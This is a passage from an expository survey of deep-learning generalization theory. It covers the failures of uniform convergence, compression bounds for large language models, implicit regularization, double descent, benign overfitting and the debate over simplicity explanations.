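Nagarajan and Kolter measured how norm-based bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, while the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a closely related bound grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times the data would cut test error to about 37% of its original value but make the bounds at least 4.8 times larger.

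The bounds have $\sqrt{m}$ in the denominator, but the norms in the numerator together grew faster. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $m$, and the distance between the final and initial weights grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$. These networks used a batch size of 1, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

The pair then argued that uniform convergence itself is the problem. Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few coordinates that determine the label and very many that contain only noise. Gradient descent starts from zero and takes one step per example. Afterwards, the informative coordinates contribute 4 to the score in the correct direction, and the weights on the noise coordinates are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

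For a new input, this sum is almost unrelated to the input's own noise, so the informative coordinates determine the classification, which is usually right. For a training example, the sum includes that example's noise vector, which contributes about 32 in the correct direction. Reversing the noise in every training example while keeping the labels changes the total to about $4 - 32 = -28$, so the classifier misclassifies every example in the reversed dataset. Yet this dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the original, because the noise is symmetric.

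Uniform convergence allows us to discard a small share of unlucky datasets, but we must discard the same ones for every classifier. Whatever we discard, some training set and its reversed twin both remain. The classifier trained on that set has a true error of at most a tiny $\epsilon$ but an error of 100% on the twin, so the bound on the gap between the two errors must be at least $1-\epsilon$. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent finds, all with test error below $\epsilon$, so the bound can't be improved by removing classifiers that generalize badly.

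Nagarajan and Kolter used a similar construction on a neural network with 100,000 hidden units that had learned to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The trained network misclassified all of the resulting points, although its error on random test points was small and fell as the training set grew. They conjectured that SGD finds functions that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities around the training points.

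The proof concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can be from true error in either direction. In the example, error on the reversed dataset is far above the true error, while a guarantee only needs to rule out true error far above training error. The proof might not apply to a one-sided bound, but the pair knew of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided, and they showed that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in their examples too. They also noted that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay.

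Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted that the method can fail for the trained model and applied it to a stand-in. They split the expected gap of the trained model $\hat{h}$ into three parts, where $L_D$ is true error, $L_S$ is training error and $Q$ is the stand-in:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_D(\hat{h}) - L_S(\hat{h})] = \mathbb{E}[L_D(\hat{h}) - L_D(Q)] + \mathbb{E}[L_D(Q) - L_S(Q)] + \mathbb{E}[L_S(Q) - L_S(\hat{h})]$$

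Uniform convergence only has to control the middle part, the stand-in's gap. For linear regression with more features than examples, they proved that uniform convergence fails for the solution fitted to noisy labels. It works for the solution fitted to the same data with the noise removed, under conditions that earlier work had shown to make the noise harmless. (They first claimed this under slightly weaker conditions, then corrected an error.) In an example modelled on the linear classifier above, discarding a few bits of information about the training data was enough to produce a suitable stand-in.

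This approach keeps uniform convergence as one part of an explanation. The other two parts need separate arguments, which must explain why fitting the noise hurt generalization so little. For a deep network trained on real images, the stand-in is not given and has to be found.

### Bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first non-vacuous bounds for the pretraining of large language models. They used compression. If a model $h$ takes $C$ bits to store, we can give it a prior probability $P(h)$ of roughly $2^{-C}$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$

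$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h)) + \log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

This kind of bound covers a single deterministic model, so it avoids the randomization used in 2017, but the model has to be small when compressed. The team trained the small version of GPT-2, an early language model, with its 124 million parameters restricted to a highly compressible set. The bound on its error in predicting the next token was 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for guessing. The bound for the ordinary GPT-2 was vacuous, and the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

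The number of examples $m$ in that bound is the number of documents. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted individual tokens instead, using a theorem that does not require them to be independent. With far more examples, they could afford much larger models. They took Meta's LLaMA2 models, stored at about two bits per weight, and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens:

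| Model | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion parameters | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | 58.26% |
| Guessing | 99.99% |

These models write good text. The guarantee covers only new next tokens after contexts already in the dataset, not new contexts. The bound is also worst for the largest model, although that model fits the data best, because its additional weights loosen the bound. By a rough calculation, 70 billion weights at two bits each add about 20 percentage points to the bound, while 7 billion add about 6.

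In practice, developers usually train larger models on more data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) therefore derives a bound for models whose ratio of parameters to tokens stays roughly constant. Two other terms in the bound, the variance of the loss across tokens and the performance lost by storing the weights less precisely, shrink as models grow. *Requential Coding* (2026) improved on that approach with a compression method based on training data that models generate themselves. Its bounds were tighter than those from 4-bit storage and tightened with scale. Unlike the LLaMA2 bounds, they also improved with model size, in step with the actual test loss, when the amount of data stayed fixed at 2 billion tokens.

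Other researchers have extended the method beyond pretraining. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training on tasks whose answers a program can check, using a method that compresses only the change from the pretrained model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers models that grade other models' output, using a bound equivalent to the one Dziugaite and Roy used.

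### Fragile measures

A tight bound can still be a poor explanation. In October 2025, Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argued that many measures are fragile, meaning that small changes in training alter them drastically while test error hardly moves. (This is Shuofeng Zhang, not the lead author of the 2016 paper.)

They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and measured the path norm as the training set grew. With SGD, the norm started at about $10^5$ and fell steadily. With Adam, another common optimizer, and the same learning rate, it fluctuated around 0.1. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, the norm jumped back to between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and then fell by four orders of magnitude. They also proved that, in networks with normalization layers, certain training schedules inflate the weights enormously while computing exactly the same function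 at every step. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights will then change for reasons unrelated to the function the network computes.

A standard PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to training settings, but it had nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, which differ greatly in difficulty. The pair also examined a 2022 compression bound for image classifiers and found that its complexity term barely changed as the training set grew. Most of the bound came from the compressed network's training error, which was large, whereas the original network had almost none. The bound may therefore reveal more about the compression than about why the original network generalizes.

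This fits with earlier large-scale comparisons from 2019 and 2020. Zhang and Louis summarize them as finding that no single measure explains generalization under all changes to training. Those comparisons often checked only whether a measure rose and fell with the test error.

Different optimizers can lead to different solutions, so one could argue that a measure should respond to the optimizer. Zhang and Louis agree for cases where the predictions change, but they object to measures that change substantially while predictions and test error stay essentially the same.

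The measure that did best in their tests does not depend on the trained weights. It is a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training set. On two-class versions of the three datasets, the bound was close to the actual error, ranked the datasets correctly by error, and fell along with the error as the training set grew. It also rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels. To compute it, they approximated the network by a Gaussian process, a simpler statistical model that very wide networks resemble. The approximation leaves out the features that a network learns during training, and the bound is the same for every optimizer, so it cannot explain why one way of training generalizes better than another.

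## The view that training favours good solutions among those that fit

A network with more capacity than it needs can fit its training data in many ways, and some of these solutions predict new data badly. Training might still reach a good solution through implicit regularization, the tendency of a training procedure to favour some solutions over others without being explicitly designed to. Zhang and colleagues explored this idea in 2016 with linear models, for which they could derive exactly which solution stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reaches.

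### The smallest solution

A linear model predicts $w^\top x$ for an input $x$. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ training inputs, and let $y$ be the vector of their targets. The model fits the training data perfectly when $Xw = y$. If there are more weights than examples and no input is a linear combination of the others, infinitely many weight vectors fit perfectly. The curvature of the loss is often used to tell good solutions from bad ones, but it is the same at all of these.

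SGD does single one out. Each step has the form

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, e_t\, x_{i_t}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $e_t$ depends on the prediction error for the example in use. Every step therefore adds a multiple of a training input. If the weights start at zero, they always remain a combination of the inputs, $w = X^\top \alpha$. Substituting this into $Xw = y$ gives $XX^\top \alpha = y$, which has exactly one solution.

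This solution also has the smallest norm. Any other perfect fit is $w + v$ with $Xv = 0$, so $v$ is at right angles to every training input and therefore to $w$. By Pythagoras, $\|w+v\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2$, which is larger than $\|w\|^2$.

If a linear model is trained on a single example with input $(3,4)$ and target 25, SGD from zero can only reach weights that are multiples of $(3,4)$. The only multiple that fits is $(3,4)$ itself, with norm 5. The weights $(43,-26)$ also fit, because $129 - 104 = 25$, but their norm is about 50. At the new input $(1,0)$, the two solutions predict 3 and 43. Training from $(40,-30)$ would have ended at $(43,-26)$, so the bias toward small weights also depends on the starting point.

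The equation for $\alpha$ uses only inner products between examples, so one can replace them with a kernel, a similarity measure that acts as an inner product in a richer set of features. Zhang and colleagues solved the resulting equations directly, without regularization. On MNIST they got a test error of 1.2% without preprocessing and 0.6% after a wavelet transform, and adding regularization improved neither. On CIFAR10, a Gaussian kernel on the pixels gave a test error of 46%. Preprocessing with 32,000 random convolutional filters reduced this to 17%, and adding regularization reduced it further to 15%.

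In the MNIST results, a smaller norm also did not mean better predictions. The wavelet transform halved the error but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. However, this compares two representations of the data, whereas the minimum-norm rule chooses among solutions within one. Norms aren't comparable across representations, since doubling every input halves the norm. The minimum-norm solution may still be a good choice within each representation, but the norm can't be used to choose between representations.

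### Large margins

Classifiers usually train on a logistic or cross-entropy loss, for which there is no smallest solution to reach, because the weights keep growing even after the model has fitted every example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that in a linear model their direction nevertheless settles down. With labels $y_n = \pm 1$, it converges to the direction of

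$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{such that } y_n w^\top x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n$$

This is the separator with the largest distance to the closest training examples.

The reason is easiest to see with an exponential loss, where each example affects the gradient in proportion to $e^{-y_n w^\top x_n}$. An example with a score $y_n w^\top x_n$ of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the decision boundary come to determine nearly all of each update.

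The theorem requires data that a linear classifier can separate, a smooth loss with an exponential tail, and a small enough step size. Unlike the minimum-norm result, it holds from any starting point. The theorem is specific to gradient descent; in the team's test, the optimizer Adam reached a different separator. After $t$ steps, the training loss shrinks like $1/t$, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks much more slowly, like $1/\log t$, so halving that distance means going from $t$ steps to about $t^2$.

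Soudry and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a convolutional network on CIFAR10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its training error fell from 0.07% to zero and its validation error from 9.1% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory explains how the loss can rise while the error falls, because growing weights increase the loss on the remaining mistakes. But the extra training improved validation accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

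For deep networks, the original theorem covers only the training of a single layer, and only once the hidden units have stopped switching on and off. Lyu and Li extended it in 2020 to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. According to *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), they also observed margins growing during training on MNIST and CIFAR. Soudry and colleagues had warned that it is unclear what a preference for certain weights implies about the function a network computes. Nonlinear networks can have many equivalent maximum-margin solutions, so some further preference would be needed to select among them.

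### Whether the randomness of SGD matters

Many researchers believed that SGD generalizes well because it computes each step from a random batch of examples. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with all 50,000 images in every step. They fixed the order of the images but at first kept random cropping and flipping. From the third row onwards, each row in the table below adds to the one before.

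| Training | Passes over the data | Updates | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training, gentler schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Gradient penalty, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68 |

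Clipping limits the length of each step, which kept training stable. The penalty came from earlier theoretical work, which had found that SGD with step size $\tau$ behaves approximately as if it were minimizing

$$L(w) + \frac{\tau}{4|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{B \in \mathcal{B}} \|\nabla L_B(w)\|^2$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on batch $B$ and $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of batches. This favours solutions at which the gradient is small on every batch separately. Geiping and colleagues added the term explicitly, using fixed blocks of images. Adding it to ordinary SGD made little difference, as one would expect if SGD already has this preference.

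They then removed the random cropping and flipping as well. On the plain images, their method reached 89.17%, against 90.07% for retuned SGD. On a fixed dataset with ten altered copies of each image, it reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD.

SGD's randomness is not necessary for good generalization, at least on CIFAR10. Longer training and gradient clipping closed about nine-tenths of the original gap between full-batch training and SGD, which suggests that full-batch training had done worse mostly because it was poorly optimized. Closing the rest took a penalty that imitates SGD's bias toward certain solutions, and every run in the table also used data augmentation and weight decay. The experiment therefore doesn't show that networks generalize equally well without any bias toward particular solutions.

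### Why error can peak and then fall

Implicit regularization helps explain double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a model grows. To see how, suppose the true value depends only on feature 1, with a weight of 1, and the label of example B is too high by 0.5.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Example B | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 |
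| New input | 1 | −1 | 0 | true value 1 |

- **One weight.** A model that uses only feature 1 cannot fit both labels. Least squares compromises on a weight of 1.25, and the prediction for the new input is wrong by 0.25.
- **Two weights.** Exactly one solution fits both labels, with weights 1 and 5. It predicts $1 - 5 = -4$ for the new input, an error of 5.
- **Three weights.** Many solutions fit. The smallest has weights of about 1, 0.05 and 0.5, and predicts 0.95, an error of 0.05.

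With two weights, the model has to use feature 2 to fit the wrong label, and because that feature barely differs between the examples, its weight must be large. This is typical of models with about as many parameters as examples. There is little or no choice among the solutions that fit, and the inputs hardly vary in some direction, so fitting the noise takes a large weight. Adding parameters makes it possible to fit the noise with smaller weights, and training favours such solutions.

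The second fall is not guaranteed. If feature 3 were 1 for the new input, the larger model's prediction would include most of the noise and be about 1.45.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) fits polynomials to noisy samples and varies how strongly the scaling of the terms favours low degrees. With fewer parameters than examples, the number of terms matters a great deal and the scaling makes no difference. Once there are more parameters than examples, the scaling matters and the number of terms hardly does. In that case, the solution depends on both the optimizer's tendency towards small weights and the designer's choice of which functions need only small weights.

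### Double descent in experiments

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named this phenomenon "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*. They described test error that follows the classical U-shaped curve as models grow, then falls again beyond the point where models can fit the training data exactly. Their examples included random forests, random-feature models and two-layer neural networks. Physicists had described the same effect by 1989.

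In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for double descent in modern deep networks. In one experiment, which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reproduces, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR10 with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong, using data augmentation and up to 4,000 epochs of Adam. Test error peaked where the networks could barely fit the training set.

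Test error could also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. To cover both cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity, roughly the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Larger networks and longer training both raise this number, and test error should peak when it is close to the size of the training set. Adding data can therefore push a model back towards the peak, and they found settings in which even quadrupling the training set made test performance worse. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines the same effect in linear models.

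Label noise matters because a model that can barely fit the training data has to distort the function it learns to match the wrong labels. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that double descent was most prominent with added noise and weaker with early stopping. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that added noise made the peak in test error higher and moved it towards larger models, and that some settings had no peak.

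Practitioners rarely see double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale, perhaps because of early stopping and similar techniques. The paper also questions whether parameter count is a good measure of complexity for nonlinear models. If it is not, the shape of the double descent curve may partly result from plotting error against parameter count.

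### When fitting noise does little harm

Fitting noise can still harm predictions even when error falls beyond the peak. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020) worked out when the minimum-norm solution predicts almost as well as possible despite fitting every noisy label. Lavie and colleagues describe this as a condition on the effective rank of the data's covariance.

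In words, the inputs must vary strongly in few directions compared with the number of examples. They must also vary weakly in far more directions than there are examples, without a few of these weak directions dominating the rest. The total variance in the weak directions must be small enough that the model still learns the real pattern from the strong ones. The solution then spreads the noise thinly over the weak directions, which absorb it much as feature 3 absorbed the wrong label in the example above. A new input has unrelated values in the weak directions, so their contributions to the prediction mostly cancel out.

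Overfitting can also be catastrophic, as at the peak of double descent, or tempered, meaning that it clearly hurts the predictions but leaves them roughly right. It seems tempered in the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on partly corrupted labels, because their test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels.

### The dispute over simplicity

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argued that a preference for simple solutions explains why networks generalize, and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did".

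One argument for this view is that much simpler models behave in the same way. Wilson fitted a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty, $\sum_j 2^j w_j^2$, that is larger for higher powers. The polynomial gave reasonable curves for structured data but could also fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process fitted CIFAR10 with partly altered labels with no training error, and its test performance declined gradually as more labels were altered, like that of the 2016 networks.

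Wilson attributes this to soft inductive biases, which favour some solutions without ruling any out. A model can then be flexible enough to fit anything and still arrive at a simple solution when one fits. According to Wilson, compression and PAC-Bayes bounds formalize this idea, because they grow with the model's own description length rather than with how much its class could fit.

The optimizer matters little in this account. Wilson argues that in large networks, good solutions occupy far more of the space of weights than bad ones, so almost any method will find them. Besides the full-batch results, the evidence includes a 2022 study by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until some fitted the data and found that the resulting networks generalized at a level competitive with SGD. Wilson concedes that it is an open question why larger networks favour compressible solutions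 more strongly.

The simple models show that these effects are not unique to deep learning, but the 2016 kernel results had already suggested this. Wilson also put in the polynomial's preference by hand, while the puzzle about networks is where their preference comes from and why it suits real data.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, press this last point. They argue as follows:

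1. The classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class of models to a small generalization gap, whatever the data are like.
2. The newer explanations instead appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, such as its small norm or short description.
3. Simplicity in this sense depends on the language of description. A change of encoding can make a long description short, and the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one parameter but infinite VC dimension.
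4. No theorem comparable to the classical ones connects the simplicity of an individual model to generalization. The claim that simpler solutions predict better is therefore a substantive assumption about the data, which the name "Occam's razor" disguises as a general principle.

Wilson's bounds look like a counterexample to the last step, since they apply to a single trained model. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under a prior chosen in advance, and that this is again an assumption about the learning problem. The bounds also hold only because few models can have short descriptions in any one language, so they still involve counting the members of a class.

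Wilson answers that the choice of programming language matters little, because a compiler from one language to another typically takes a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible beside terabytes of training data. This argument works for language models but less well for CIFAR10. The bound there depends on the number of examples, and with 50,000 examples, a one-kilobyte description already gives a penalty of about 24 percentage points.

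The bounds also do not explain benign overfitting in the strict sense of near-optimal predictions. Suppose that 10% of yes/no labels are flipped at random, in both the training data and new data. A model that fits every training label has to encode which ones are flipped, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. Wilson's bound on its error is then at least about 40%, even if its actual error is close to the unavoidable 10%.

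Both sides accept the theorem that a network will generalize if it fits its training data and compresses well enough. Wilson considers this an explanation, but Sterkenburg and colleagues want to know why networks trained on real data turn out to be compressible in the first place. Wilson answers that real-world data also tend to have short descriptions, which is the kind of assumption that Sterkenburg and colleagues say the explanation needs.

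This view assumes that the preferences of networks suit the data, and how widely that holds is an empirical question. Wilson cites 2024 work which found that even convolutional networks, designed for images, have preferences that suit tabular data. But Sterkenburg and colleagues cite 2025 work by Teney and colleagues, which found that the simplicity preference of standard networks is nearly optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data.
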